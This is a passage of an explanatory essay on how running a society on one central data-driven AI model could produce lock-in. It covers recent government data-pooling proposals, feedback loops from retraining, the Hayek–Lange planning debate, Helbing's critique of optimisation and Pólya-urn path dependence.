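# Lock-in from running a society on one data-driven model: how it could arise and how to avoid it

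## What would it mean to run a society on one data-driven model?

Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it has become very hard or impossible, even if a better one exists. One worry about lock-in involves a government that gathers a country's records in one place and uses a single AI system trained on them to guide decisions on health, schooling, spending and law. Such a system is a central model, meaning one data-driven system whose predictions or recommendations guide decisions across a whole society. Supporters expect better services and less waste. Critics, including the computational social scientist Dirk Helbing, doubt that any central controller can keep up with a complex society. Some add that the system would be trained on past data, guide decisions, and then be retrained on data from a society those decisions had changed.

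### Proposals, and how far they have got

Larry Ellison, co-founder and chief technology officer of the software company Oracle, has argued for pooling a country's data in one database that an AI model can read. He told Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 12 February 2025 that anyone who wants to give a model that data today has to visit "3,000 databases", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’* (2025). Ellison said that with a single database, a government could "ask whatever question you like".

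Ellison expected AI to improve social services, save governments "vast amounts of money" and make whole populations healthier, according to the World Governments Summit's own release, *Oracle CTO* (2025). For farming, the model would need data on every farm, the utilities, the borders and the climate. For health, it would need diagnostic data, electronic records and genomes, and Ellison promised earlier diagnosis and cheaper care. He also wanted to use the pooled data to catch fraud, and Bloomberg Law's *Oracle's Ellison Calls for Governments to Unify Data to Feed AI* (2025) lists procurement among the records to merge.

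The release gives no figures for any of these gains, and Arab News' *Governments need centralized AI centers with accurate data for better public services* (2025) points out that Oracle's best-known product is a database system. But vendors aren't the only ones who complain about fragmentation. Pascal Soriot, chief executive of the drug company AstraZeneca, told the same summit that scattered health data hold back care. The obvious objection is security, since a single store holding all the data is a better target than any of 3,000 smaller ones. Ellison's answer was to use modern systems in secure data centres within each country.

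Five weeks later, on 20 March 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14243, a step towards pooled data in the United States for the narrower purpose of finding waste, fraud and abuse. The order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (White House, 2025), requires agency heads, as far as the law allows, to give designated officials prompt access to all unclassified records, let agencies share and consolidate those records, and remove internal guidance that stands in the way. It also claims for the federal government "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that take federal money. It does not name any AI model.

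Citizenship records are an example of joining databases in practice, although the authority here is a different order, number 14248, on elections. Since 1986 a system called SAVE has let public bodies check the immigration status of people who apply for benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security extended it to Social Security records and opened it to bulk searches, so that states can check registered voters. A district court set the extension aside, but on 25 September 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court let it run while the appeal proceeds, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The vote was six to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. One member of the organisations that sued is a Louisiana voter whose Social Security record did not show that she had become a citizen. The court accepted that, with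 the new system running, she would probably have had to supply further proof. The immigration agency also holds a separate "data lake" of tax, employment, medical and biometric records, according to Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*.

The newest American step, America.gov, leaves government data decentralized. Trump launched it on 29 September 2026 as a single website where people ask questions about federal services in plain language. It uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and is expected to handle passport renewals and similar transactions later in the year, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Agencies still keep custody of their own records, and the founding order disclaims any intention of creating a central file on individuals, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts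 "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*.

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to write and revise laws with AI, under a new Regulatory Intelligence Office in the Cabinet, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). The planned system would link laws to court rulings and public services, track their effects on the economy and society, and recommend changes. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem* reports a promise to make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster, but this is a target and covers only speed. A government white paper of January 2026 went further and described a "digital twin" of the law, a live digital copy that proposes amendments and connects to enforcement and the courts, according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic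 Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). The white paper also describes AI as an assistant and leaves final decisions to people, as Nandkeolyar reports in *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos*.

By 20 November 2026 the lawmaking system was still in development. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports a speech in which Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said that the government hopes to open the system to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027, and that specialists will review its drafts. In April 2026 the Emirati Cabinet set another goal that may matter more, which is to move half of federal government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks themselves) within two years. Two months later the prime minister approved a single authority for AI and government data, with the job of improving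 data sharing between public bodies, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*.

### Data, model, goal and authority

Talk of "running a country on AI" usually conflates pooled data, one model, one goal function and authority to act. A goal function is the single number an optimising system tries to maximise or minimise. A society could have any one of these four without the others. For example, many rival models could use the same national database, and agencies that share no data could all use the same model. A government could also pool all its data and consult one model daily, but still leave each decision to an official who is free to ignore the model's answer.

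The rows below run roughly from advice towards control.

| Plan | Pooled data | One model | One goal function | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Order 14243 | Unclassified agency records | None named | A purpose, no number | Officials keep it |
| Ellison's proposal | All national data | "The AI model" | None; people ask questions | None |
| America.gov | Agencies keep their own | Two | None | Answers now, transactions planned |
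| UAE lawmaking system | Laws, rulings, services, public opinion | One system, in development | Quality of life as a yardstick, no number | Drafts, for specialists to review |
| Expanded SAVE | Immigration and Social Security records | None; it looks for matching records | None | An unconfirmed result obliges officials to ask the voter for proof |
| UAE agentic target | Wider sharing planned | Not specified | None announced | AI agents carry out government work |

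No country now runs on a central model. Ellison's proposal is the most sweeping in its use of data, but it would give the model only an advisory role. The Emirati plans come nearest to the full combination, but their lawmaking system is unfinished and its goal has been stated only in general terms. Al Hammadi wants to judge laws by their effect on people's quality of life. That would become a goal function if someone turned quality of life into an index and set the system to raise it.

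A plan's formal place on this scale can mislead. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, complexity scientists at the University of Zaragoza, warn in *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) that human supervision can become rubber-stamping when the machine supplies the framing, the options and the default. Real authority depends on whether the official has the time, information and incentive to disagree. A specialist who reviews three machine-written drafts a month has that authority, but one who reviews three hundred probably doesn't.

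### How a model learns, and what happens when it learns again

Suppose an education ministry has records on 2,000 people who took vocational courses. A year later, 700 of the 1,000 who studied welding had a job, compared with 600 of the 1,000 who studied textile repair. The simplest model of these records is two numbers, 0.7 and 0.6, used to predict next year's students' chances of having a job a year after their course. A large AI model has billions of adjustable numbers, but in both cases "learning" only means that a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples as closely as possible. The fitted model reflects whatever regularities are in the records, including ones that people could change. For example, textile graduates may have done worse because their workshop had old machines.

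To decide which courses to fund, a ministry needs a goal function as well as predictions. If it wants the most graduates in work for each place it funds, the next places go to welding. If it instead wants the highest average earnings per student, counting those without a job as earning nothing, the result can change. If welders in work earn 2,000 a month and textile repairers in work earn 2,500, welding yields 0.7 × 2,000 = 1,400 per student and textile repair yields 0.6 × 2,500 = 1,500, so the places go to textile repair. The data and the employment predictions are the same in both cases, so the choice of goal is a political decision that pooling more data can't settle.

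Retraining means fitting a model again on newer data, which its earlier use may have influenced. Suppose the ministry chose the employment goal and moved money to welding. The welding course buys better equipment, and 750 of its next 1,000 graduates find work. The textile course loses its best teacher, and only 500 of its next 1,000 do. The retrained model now has employment rates of 0.75 for welding and 0.50 for textiles. Both are accurate, but the gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 25, partly because the ministry acted on the earlier gap.

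Computer scientists call the influence of a prediction on the outcome it predicts performativity. After more rounds of retraining, the numbers may stop changing. The ministry then has a performatively stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged because it fits the data its own use produces. A body of mathematics covers when repeated retraining leads to such a model. A stable model can still be a poor guide. For example, textile repair might have placed 800 in 1,000 with new machines, but the ministry's records would not show this.

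### The argument in six steps

The case for expecting lock-in from a central model extends this small example to a whole country.

1. The state pools its data. Separate offices stop keeping their own records in their own categories, so fewer independent accounts of the same facts survive.
2. A model learns past patterns from the pool, including those that reflect old policy, old prejudice or plain error.
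3. Decisions follow the model's predictions. Officials may have to follow them, or may simply find that agreeing is quicker and safer for their careers.
4. Behaviour adapts. Students apply for the courses that get funded, employers recruit from them, and colleges hire to match.
5. New data carry the imprint of those decisions. Retraining then confirms patterns that the model's earlier use helped to make.
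6. Alternatives go untested and the means of leaving decay. The closed course produces no records, its teachers find other work, and in time few people remember how the ministry decided such things before.

Steps 3 to 5 form a self-reinforcing feedback loop, in which an outcome makes its own repetition more likely. This is the weakest part of the argument, because loops of this kind can also correct themselves. If the ministry trains too many welders, some of them fail to find work, the model's number for welding falls the next time it is retrained, and money flows back to other courses. The loop tends to reinforce an outcome where attention and money improve whatever receives them, and to correct it where crowding makes it worse.

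Step 6 depends on two omissions that governments can avoid. The first is a failure to explore, that is, to try options that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. A ministry that kept a few textile courses open, with good machines, would find out what it was missing. The second is a loss of correctability, the practical ability to detect a wrong decision, contest it and reverse it. Al Bayan reports that Al Hammadi gave the example of a trade licence processed and issued by an AI agent. She said the applicant must be able to learn who is responsible and to object to a wrong or biased decision. That protects a person against an error in a single case, but it does less against a pattern across thousands of decisions that each look reasonable alone.

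A similar loop can arise without a state plan. People ask chatbots about their health, money and work and act on the answers, and companies then train the next chatbots on the resulting behaviour. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that keeping machine-written text out of the training data would not break this loop, because the people who write the remaining text have already taken the chatbots' advice. Decision-makers form a monoculture when many of them rely on the same or very similar models. Ten ministries could form one by each licensing the same product, even if they shared no data. The two researchers are cautious about how much of this has happened, because most studies so far measure whether people use or would use AI advice, and few observe people acting on it in decisions that matter.

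### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Lock-in" often serves as a label for three different claims, and evidence for one regularly passes for evidence of another.

Narrowing means that variety shrinks. On the hottest day of the year, nearly everyone in an office drinks something cold. The variety of drinks falls sharply, but it would have fallen whatever people drank the week before, and it returns when the weather cools. So narrowing can occur without either of the other two.

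Dependence on the start means that the outcome varies with where the system began. Students in a lecture course tend to keep the seats they took in the first week, so the seating plan in week ten reflects who happened to arrive early in week one. The students are still as spread out as they were at the start, and any of them could move tomorrow. More generally, a process is path dependent when its later outcomes depend on its earlier events, including small or accidental ones. Economists have worked out mathematically how small early leads can grow.

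The third claim, difficulty of leaving, is that a bad outcome is hard to escape. A tenant views every flat in a street, picks the one that suits her best and signs a twelve-month lease. The order in which she saw the flats didn't affect her choice, and the flats on the street are as varied as before. Her neighbours then start playing the drums, and moving out would cost her the rest of the year's rent.

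The three can also occur together. Every country settles on one side of the road to drive on, which side depends on history, and switching is expensive. This lock-in is harmless because neither side is better. A central model is more worrying because it might settle on something worse than the available alternatives and remove the evidence that they were better.

In government, too, one of these claims can be true without the others. A ministry's model might cut the number of courses from forty to ten, but the ministry might still be able to reopen the other thirty next year. Two countries might install identical software, give it different historical data, and end up with different but equally varied sets of courses. A third country might keep all forty courses but become unable to run its colleges without the system, because the staff who used to do the planning have left.

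Each claim also needs its own test. Researchers can detect narrowing by counting options before and after, but they need a comparison group to show that the model caused it. They can learn how hard it is to leave when somebody tries to, or at least estimates what leaving would take. Dependence on the start is the hardest to observe, because it requires running the same process several times from different starting points, and a country has only one history. To test it, researchers have to rely on simulations and on experiments small enough to repeat.

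## Could one central system decide better than many separate ones?

Lock-in does harm only if a society gets stuck with something worse than it could have had. The risk of harm therefore depends a lot on whether one central system would decide better than the offices, firms and households that now decide separately, and for some problems it clearly would.

### The case for one centre

A central system can detect patterns that are too rare to notice in any one place. Suppose a new drug gives 1 patient in 10,000 a rare illness. A hospital that gives it to 2,000 people will probably see no cases, and if it sees one, its doctors have little reason to suspect the drug. Five hundred such hospitals treat a million people and see about 100 cases, so someone who can read all their records together has a good chance of finding the cause. Fraud can go unnoticed for the same reason, because a person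 who claims one benefit in three cities looks honest to each city's office. Even critics accept that combining data can help. *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (Helbing, 2015) lists several good uses of very large datasets, including screening financial transactions for crime, balancing a city's energy supply and demand, and tailoring medicines to patients.

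Separate decisions also go wrong because the people who make them don't bear all the consequences. The economist Arthur Pigou described a case with two roads between the same two towns. In a version with round numbers, the motorway always takes 60 minutes. The shortcut takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer people do, so it takes 30 if half the drivers use it. Because the shortcut is never slower than the motorway, all the drivers take it, and they all need 60 minutes. A controller who sent half of them to the motorway would make nobody slower and cut the average to 45 minutes.

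Some choices need a single plan from the start. Radio stations that each pick their own frequency interfere with one another, and a power grid fails unless supply matches demand across the whole network from second to second.

The present system is also a flawed benchmark, because its officials get tired, make mistakes and sometimes favour their friends. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) says that people turned to data-driven decisions because of such limits in human judgement and because they wanted objectivity.

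### Mises, Lange and Hayek

Economists argued about central decision-making for decades before any computer could make such decisions. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a state which owned every factory and mine could not plan rationally. Suppose its planners have to choose between a railway tunnel through a mountain and a longer line around it. The tunnel needs more labour and explosives, and the detour needs more steel and fuel. The planners need a common unit to compare the two, and market economies use prices for this. But prices for steelworks and drilling machines come from trade between owners, and a fully socialist state is the only owner, so there is no trade to set them.

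Oskar Lange, a Polish economist and a socialist, accepted in the 1930s that planners needed prices that reflect scarcity. He proposed that a planning board set them by trial and error. The board announces a price, looks for a shortage or a surplus, and adjusts:

new price = old price + k × (demand − supply)

Here k sets how much the price changes for a given shortage. Suppose that at a steel price of p, factories order 220 − 10p tonnes and mills produce 20 + 10p. At a price of 8, factories order 140 tonnes but mills produce only 100. With k at 0.025, the shortage of 40 tonnes raises the price to 9. The price then rises to 9.5 and 9.75, and approaches 10, where orders and output are both 120. The board doesn't need to know the two formulas, because it can tell from a shortage or surplus which way to move the price. But it must avoid overreacting, since in this example any k above 0.1 makes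 the price swing further from 10 each time.

Lange's board looks for the right prices for known goods made by known methods. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek thought the hard part was finding out what the goods, methods and needs are in the first place. Much of this knowledge is specific to a time and place. A shipping agent, for example, knows which freighter is about to leave half empty. In Hayek's best-known example, tin becomes scarcer because a mine has failed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises and thousands of users start to economise, though hardly any of them know the reason or need to know it.

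*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) separates Hayek's diagnosis from his claim about institutions. The diagnosis is that the knowledge that matters is dispersed, tied to situations, and often changes too quickly for a centre to use it. The institutional claim is that the people who have this knowledge must therefore make the decisions. Someone can accept the diagnosis and still want some things done centrally. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives auctions and elections as examples. In a sealed-bid auction for a painting, each bidder alone knows what it is worth to her and decides what to bid, while one auctioneer collects the bids and applies a fixed rule.

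Hayek did not prove that markets should run everything. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) presents a reading of Hayek by Bowles, Kirman and Sethi, who treat his market as an algorithm. How well it handles information depends on institutions, competition and the type of knowledge involved. For example, the price of tin does not reflect the smoke from the smelter unless someone taxes the smoke.

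### What faster computers change

In the 1930s Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins also raised a more practical objection, that planners would have to solve hundreds of thousands of equations and the answers would come too late. In a reply published in 1967, after his death, Lange wrote that a computer could now solve them in less than a second.

He was too optimistic about the machines of his day, but computers have since become much faster. The standard method for solving n linear equations takes about (2/3)n³ steps, or about 7 × 10¹⁷ for a million goods. A computer that does 10¹⁵ steps a second would need about eleven minutes, and today's largest machines are around a thousand times faster. A real plan would cover far more than a million goods, because it would have to treat steel in Hamburg in March and steel in Munich in May as different goods. But most goods aren't used to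 make most other goods, so most entries in the table are zero, and programmers can use that to reduce the number of steps.

Sensors also help the planner. An IMF article (2025) argues optimistically that watches, phones and payment systems now record many activities that were hard to record 25 years ago, and that this could give us a more accurate picture of the economy.

Hayek's defenders reply that much knowledge is tacit: people can use it but can't put it into words. A mechanic, for example, can hear that a bearing is about to fail but can't explain how she knows. This objection is weaker than it used to be, because a model trained on recordings of 10,000 bearings may learn to detect the fault without her explanation. A central system lacks access to tacit knowledge only where that knowledge leaves no recorded trace, though there may be a lot of such knowledge. Coyle (2022), in *Socializing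 Data*, argues that data cannot capture much of the richness of life, and that AI will bring human progress only if its users choose not to use some of the available data.

Some knowledge arises only when people choose, and this is the part of Hayek's argument that is hardest to overcome with a computer. A nurse may not know whether she would move to another city for 15 percent more pay until someone offers her the job and she has to decide. Before that, there is no settled fact for a sensor to record. A model can predict her choice from what similar nurses did, and the prediction will often be good. Predictions become less reliable as the choice becomes less like earlier ones, and for a new product or a new kind of work there may be no similar choices to use.

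This is also difficult to test. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares central planning with polycentric planning, in which several centres plan side by side. The test is an allocation problem in which the recipe for each product stays fixed. An experiment like this can show which arrangement calculates better, but it can't settle Hayek's question, because the planners don't yet have anything to discover.

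### What Chile's Project Cybersyn did

Chile's Project Cybersyn (1971–1973) is the best-known attempt to manage an economy with computers. Salvador Allende's socialist government had nationalised many firms and needed a way to manage them. Fernando Flores, an official at the state development corporation, asked for help from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. The standard history is Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

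Factories sent figures on output, raw materials and absent workers to Santiago by telex, a network of machines that exchanged typed messages. A mainframe computer compared the figures with their expected range and flagged anything unusual. Beer wanted factory managers to have time to solve a problem before the system alerted the level above them, so the design was less centralised than its reputation. His team also worked on a simulator of the economy and built a futuristic operations room with seven chairs and wall displays.

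Cybersyn's operations room was a prototype and never ran the economy. The system did not set prices, maximise any national goal function or cover every nationalised firm. Its clearest success came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government. Officials used the telex network to learn which roads were open and where goods were short, and to direct the trucks that were still running. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

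People on both sides of the planning debate cite Cybersyn, but it's weak evidence for either side because it was never completed and it ran during a political crisis. The part that most clearly worked was a message network that let people share local news quickly, which didn't require a model of the economy.

### Helbing's critique

Dirk Helbing has a doctorate in physics and is known for models of crowds and traffic, according to the author's note in his *Google as God?* (2013). Besides the 2015 paper, he wrote a manifesto with eight co-authors, including the economist Bruno Frey and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. It came out first in German and then in English as *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* in Scientific American. The manifesto ends with ten principles, the first of which is to decentralise information systems.

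He makes the case most briefly in *Society Is Not A Machine, Optimization Not The Right Paradigm!*, an essay for Edge, a website that publishes scientists' writing. He says that optimising a society from data might work if we knew the right goal function and if the world were simple, predictable and slow to change. He thinks none of these conditions holds, and he prefers adaptation and resilience, the ability to cope with shocks.

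The latest version of the paper, *Revisiting big data optimism* (Mahajan and Helbing, 2026), describes the problem more mildly. It says that data-driven tools "do not always" make people more empowered or treat them more fairly, and that the pursuit of optimality fails without a careful look at ethical risks and side effects. But it proposes a bolder remedy. An earlier version from July 2025 called for a more balanced approach to big data, whereas this one calls for a "fundamental reorientation" towards resilience and public participation in oversight.

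The manifesto's boldest claim is that complexity grows faster than data, and data faster than the ability to process them. Checking this assertion would require a measure of complexity that can be compared with data, and neither the manifesto nor the Edge essay proposes one. The best argument for it is that doubling the number of connected devices roughly quadruples the possible interactions. A thousand devices form 499,500 pairs, and 2,000 form almost two million. But the devices in most pairs never affect each other, and good models leave out most of the detail, as when an engineer predicts the pressure in a tyre without tracking individual molecules.

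The manifesto's own forecasting doesn't inspire confidence either. It predicted that in about ten years the world's data would double every 12 hours. At that rate, the data would grow by a factor of about 10²²⁰ in a year, far too much to store in the observable universe, which has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

*When we can trust computers (and when we can't)* argues that no dataset is large enough for systems that are very sensitive to small inaccuracies. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely gives about ten more days of useful forecasts, and the ten days after that require another thousandfold increase in precision. A faster computer doesn't remove this limit. The limit also applies to a mayor or a shopkeeper, so it is a reason to correct mistakes quickly. It favours separate decision-makers only where they see the results of their decisions sooner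 than a central system would.

Helbing and his co-authors also say that improving one part of a complex society almost inevitably makes another part worse. They speculate that the fitness bracelets insurers hand out to prevent heart disease might lead to more hip operations. They also mention the 2009 swine flu vaccination campaign, after which some people developed narcolepsy, a sleep disorder. This harm was real, but the case supports both sides of the argument over central systems, because doctors in Finland and Sweden noticed the first cases and researchers then confirmed the link by joining vaccination records with patient records.

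Helbing cites Google Flu Trends as a case in which plentiful data led to poor predictions. From 2008, this service estimated the spread of flu from Google searches. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks. *Big Data Analytics = Machine Learning + Cloud Computing* (2016) says they attributed the errors to "big data hubris", the belief that large datasets can replace older methods altogether, and to Google's repeated changes to its search engine, which affected what people searched for. Helbing adds that advertisements influenced searches too.

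So Google was measuring flu with an instrument that it kept altering for other reasons. A central model would have the same trouble whenever the offices that supply its data changed their forms or rules. But the failure doesn't count against central data in general. Lazer's team found that a simple projection from older reports of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which are also a national pool of data, did better than Google. Doctors had produced those reports to track flu, and that made up for the smaller quantity of data.

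### What one goal function can hide

Helbing's strongest argument concerns the choice of goal. The manifesto argues that there is no way to determine which goal a society should maximise, whether income per head, sustainability, happiness or life expectancy. In the 2015 paper, he adds that a bad choice may take years to show and could be disastrous if everyone has made it. This is an argument about values, and no measurement could confirm or refute it, but traffic provides an everyday example of how the problem arises.

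*Agentic Digital Twins* (Burr, Enzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation app with a setting, θ, that controls how aggressively it reroutes drivers. At θ = 0, drivers keep to their usual roads and travel times are predictable. At θ = 1, the app reroutes aggressively to shorten each journey. The average trip is shorter, but travel times vary more because some drivers find fast roads while others get stuck in jams caused by the rerouting. The paper combines the average travel time and its variation into a single "social cost" and finds that it is lowest near θ = 0.3.

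Some invented figures show the hidden choice. Suppose the average trip takes 40 − 6θ minutes and the variance, a standard measure of spread, is 10 + 100θ². The quantity to minimise is the average plus w times the variance, where the weight w expresses how much people care about predictability. This quantity is lowest at θ = 0.03/w.

| Weight w | Best θ | Average trip (minutes) | Typical deviation (minutes) |
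|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 39.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 38.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 36.4 | 6.8 |

Each row is the best answer for its weight, and choosing the weight is a political decision, like the education ministry's choice between jobs and earnings. A freelancer with flexible hours might prefer the bottom row, and a nurse who can't be late for her shift might prefer the top one. A control room that displayed only the total cost would hide this disagreement. No row accounts for the people who live along the newly popular shortcuts, because the goal function includes only drivers.

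Burr and colleagues call the low point at 0.3 "performatively stable", but their curve doesn't show that. Write D(θ) for the traffic that results from a setting θ, and Risk(θ, D) for how badly that setting scores on traffic D. By the standard definition, which they quote, a setting s is stable if θ = s gives the lowest value of

Risk(θ, D(s))

with the traffic held fixed at D(s). On their curve the traffic changes along with the setting, so the lowest point minimises

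Risk(θ, D(θ)).

This makes it an optimum. Burr and colleagues themselves use the second formula for a more powerful "Traffic Governor", which shapes a city's traffic on purpose.

We can test whether 0.3 is stable by holding fixed the traffic it produces and checking whether another setting would score better on that traffic. If the cost depends only on travel times, every setting passes this test. In the invented example, the fixed traffic has an average travel time of 38.2 minutes and a variance of 19 whatever the value of θ, so all settings tie and count as stable.

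The distinction matters for lock-in because retraining can hold an operator at a stable point that is far from the best, as it could with the ministry's courses. At an optimum, however, no other choice does better by the chosen measure, and an operator who comes to care about something else can change the weight and move. Burr and colleagues have other, possibly good, reasons to expect lock-in that don't follow from the curve, such as roads, signals and sensors built around the system's categories.

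### Scientific forestry and the value of variety

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James C. Scott made a historical case against optimising one measured quantity. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells it and applies it to AI. In the eighteenth century, German foresters began to treat the forest as little more than a source of timber. They planted timber trees at exact intervals and removed the undergrowth. Output and revenue rose, and the method became the world standard for the next century.

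The undergrowth had no value in the foresters' accounts, but it had fed the soil and sheltered birds, insects and game. The new forests suffered more from disease and storms. Later foresters had to add fertilisers and insecticides and bring back birds and insects. The damage took several generations to become visible, and until then the measured results were excellent.

Scott's forest shows that a goal function can look right for a long time while it does damage. It is weaker evidence about central control, because a private owner who cared only about timber could have planted the same rows. It's also a single case, and Scott chose it because it went wrong. Many simple measures are useful. *The sterile society* argues that measures that stand in for what people really want help large organisations coordinate and learn. It adds that intense optimisation suits some industrial processes and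 safety-critical systems, but becomes self-defeating in systems that need a broad stock of ideas and habits to stay healthy.

Helbing thinks society as a whole is such a system. He warns of a "diversity collapse" in which many people end up behaving alike, and compares it to the loss of species in an ecosystem. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) gives a reason variety might matter: people who see the world differently notice different errors. A related worry is that people who all take the same advice stop judging independently.

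The empirical evidence is weaker than the argument. Helbing cites a map of innovation that he says shows fundamental innovation occurring mainly in free and democratic societies. In the Edge essay, he cites a study by Heinrich Nax and Anke Schorr, who found that dismantling democracy can bring short-run economic gains but lowers growth in the long run. Both sources concern democracy, not social diversity, and neither tests a central model. In 2015 Helbing also expected China to become more democratic "in the coming years", partly because of a statistical link between national income and democracy, but by 2026 it had not.

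Helbing proposes spreading the risk, as an investor does with a portfolio. Suppose ten regions each need a goal, and every choice has a 10 percent chance of being bad. If one centre chooses a single goal for all of them, there is a 10 percent chance that all ten suffer. If each region chooses for itself, and their errors are independent, that chance falls to one in ten billion. On average one region suffers under either arrangement, but when regions choose separately, one in trouble can compare itself with the other nine. However, a centre that chose more carefully than the regions, and was wrong only 2 percent of the time, would cause fewer failures on average.

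### Can a centre keep its advantages and avoid the dangers?

Defenders of central systems can reply that these systems need not pursue one fixed number. The traffic authority could publish the whole table above, add a column for noise on residential streets, and let an elected council choose the row each year. Helbing himself would give opposition parties access to the government's most powerful machines, because parties will always need to argue about the goal. These measures answer much of his objection when results come in quickly. They help less in a case like the forest, where a council that reviewed the goal every year would have seen only good results for decades.

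A centre can also delegate. In Pigou's example, the controller could put a toll on the shortcut instead of assigning routes. A toll that drivers dislike as much as 30 extra minutes of driving would split the traffic in half, since a 30-minute drive plus the toll would be as unattractive as the motorway. Drivers in a hurry would pay it and the rest would take the motorway, so the toll uses knowledge that only the drivers have. They gain as a group only if the authority spends the toll money on something they want. Singapore already uses tolls in roughly this way, adjusting road prices to shape traffic. Such pricing is close to what Lange had in mind, and it leaves the choice to individuals, as Hayek wanted.

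The campaign to eradicate smallpox combined a central goal with a method discovered locally. The World Health Organization aimed to eliminate the disease everywhere and at first relied on vaccinating whole populations. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, health workers who were short of vaccine tried vaccinating only the people around each case, and the outbreak stopped. The campaign adopted their method in other countries, and in 1980 the organisation declared the disease eradicated. This result is also evidence against the manifesto's claim that an improvement in one place almost inevitably does harm in another. But success depended on local staff who were free to depart from the plan, and on a goal that almost nobody disputed.

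Separate systems can fail in their own ways. *AI and resilience*, a 2026 editorial, credits AI with better forecasting and coordination, but warns that it can also concentrate control. Giving every household or company its own AI would avoid that concentration, but it wouldn't ensure coordination. Burr and colleagues imagine carmakers that each run their own fleet by fixed rules. One fleet changes lanes to avoid congestion, another reacts as if the road were obstructed, the city's buses slow down as a precaution, and a jam forms with nothing blocking the road. The Edge essay uses the same kind of jam to argue for distributed control, in which driver-assistance systems respond to nearby traffic. Neither source gives measurements, but together they suggest that distributed control works when someone has designed the rules to fit together.

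Burr and colleagues cite a simulation by Christoph Binder and others in which each electric car charges when electricity is cheapest. This makes sense for each owner, but the cars all start at once and create a peak in demand that can destabilise the grid. Since 2022, British regulations have required new home chargers to wait for a random delay, by default up to ten minutes, before they respond to a price signal. This national rule staggers the charging without a central computer having to schedule each car.

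## How does a path become self-reinforcing?

Some options win only because they got ahead early. This can happen whether one central authority makes the decisions or millions of people decide separately. An urn of coloured balls is the simplest model of how an early lead can last.

### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

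Suppose the first draw is red, which has a chance of 1/2. The urn now holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red rises to 2/3. A second red raises it to 3/4. If the third draw is black, which has a chance of 1/4, the urn holds three red balls and two black, and red's share is 60 percent. Two blacks followed by a red were equally likely at the start and would have left red's share at 40 percent.

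Each draw matters less than the one before. With three red balls among five, one more red ball raises the red share from 60 to 67 percent. With 3,000 among 5,000, it raises the share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The share also has no tendency to drift, because if 60 percent of the balls are red, on average 60 percent of the new balls will be red.

So the share settles, but the level it settles at depends on luck in the early draws. From this starting urn, every final share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely, and one run in five ends with one colour above 90 percent. The political scientist Paul Pierson points out in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) that a hundred runs would probably give a hundred different outcomes.

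The mix of colours in the urn depends on how it started, even though neither colour disappears. The mix also becomes harder to change as balls are added. With seven red balls and three black, an outsider can restore an even split by adding four black balls, but with 7,000 red and 3,000 black, it takes 4,000.

One colour takes over completely if reinforcement is stronger than proportional. For example, if the chance of drawing each colour depends on the square of its number of balls, three red balls and one black give a 9/10 chance of red instead of 3/4. If the chance depends on the square root, reinforcement is weaker than proportional and the effect of the early draws fades.

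| Reinforcement | Chance of red when 60% of balls are red | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker (square root) | 55% | Half and half |
| Proportional | 60% | Any share, decided early |
| Stronger (square) | 69% | One colour takes over |

If an urn holds three red balls and one black, the chance that black is never drawn again is about 68 percent under the square rule and zero under the proportional rule. Pierson suspects that much of social life is closer to processes with only two possible endings than to the ordinary urn, which follows the proportional rule. A ministry that divides its budget in proportion to each course's successful graduates resembles the ordinary urn, while one that gives nearly everything to the course with the best record is closer to the square rule.

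### Arthur's two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave a reason to follow the crowd that the urn lacks, which is that many technologies improve as more people adopt them. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that small random events can then lock an economy into one technology, which need not be the best one. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall had speculated in 1890 that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but he couldn't work out which firm that would be.

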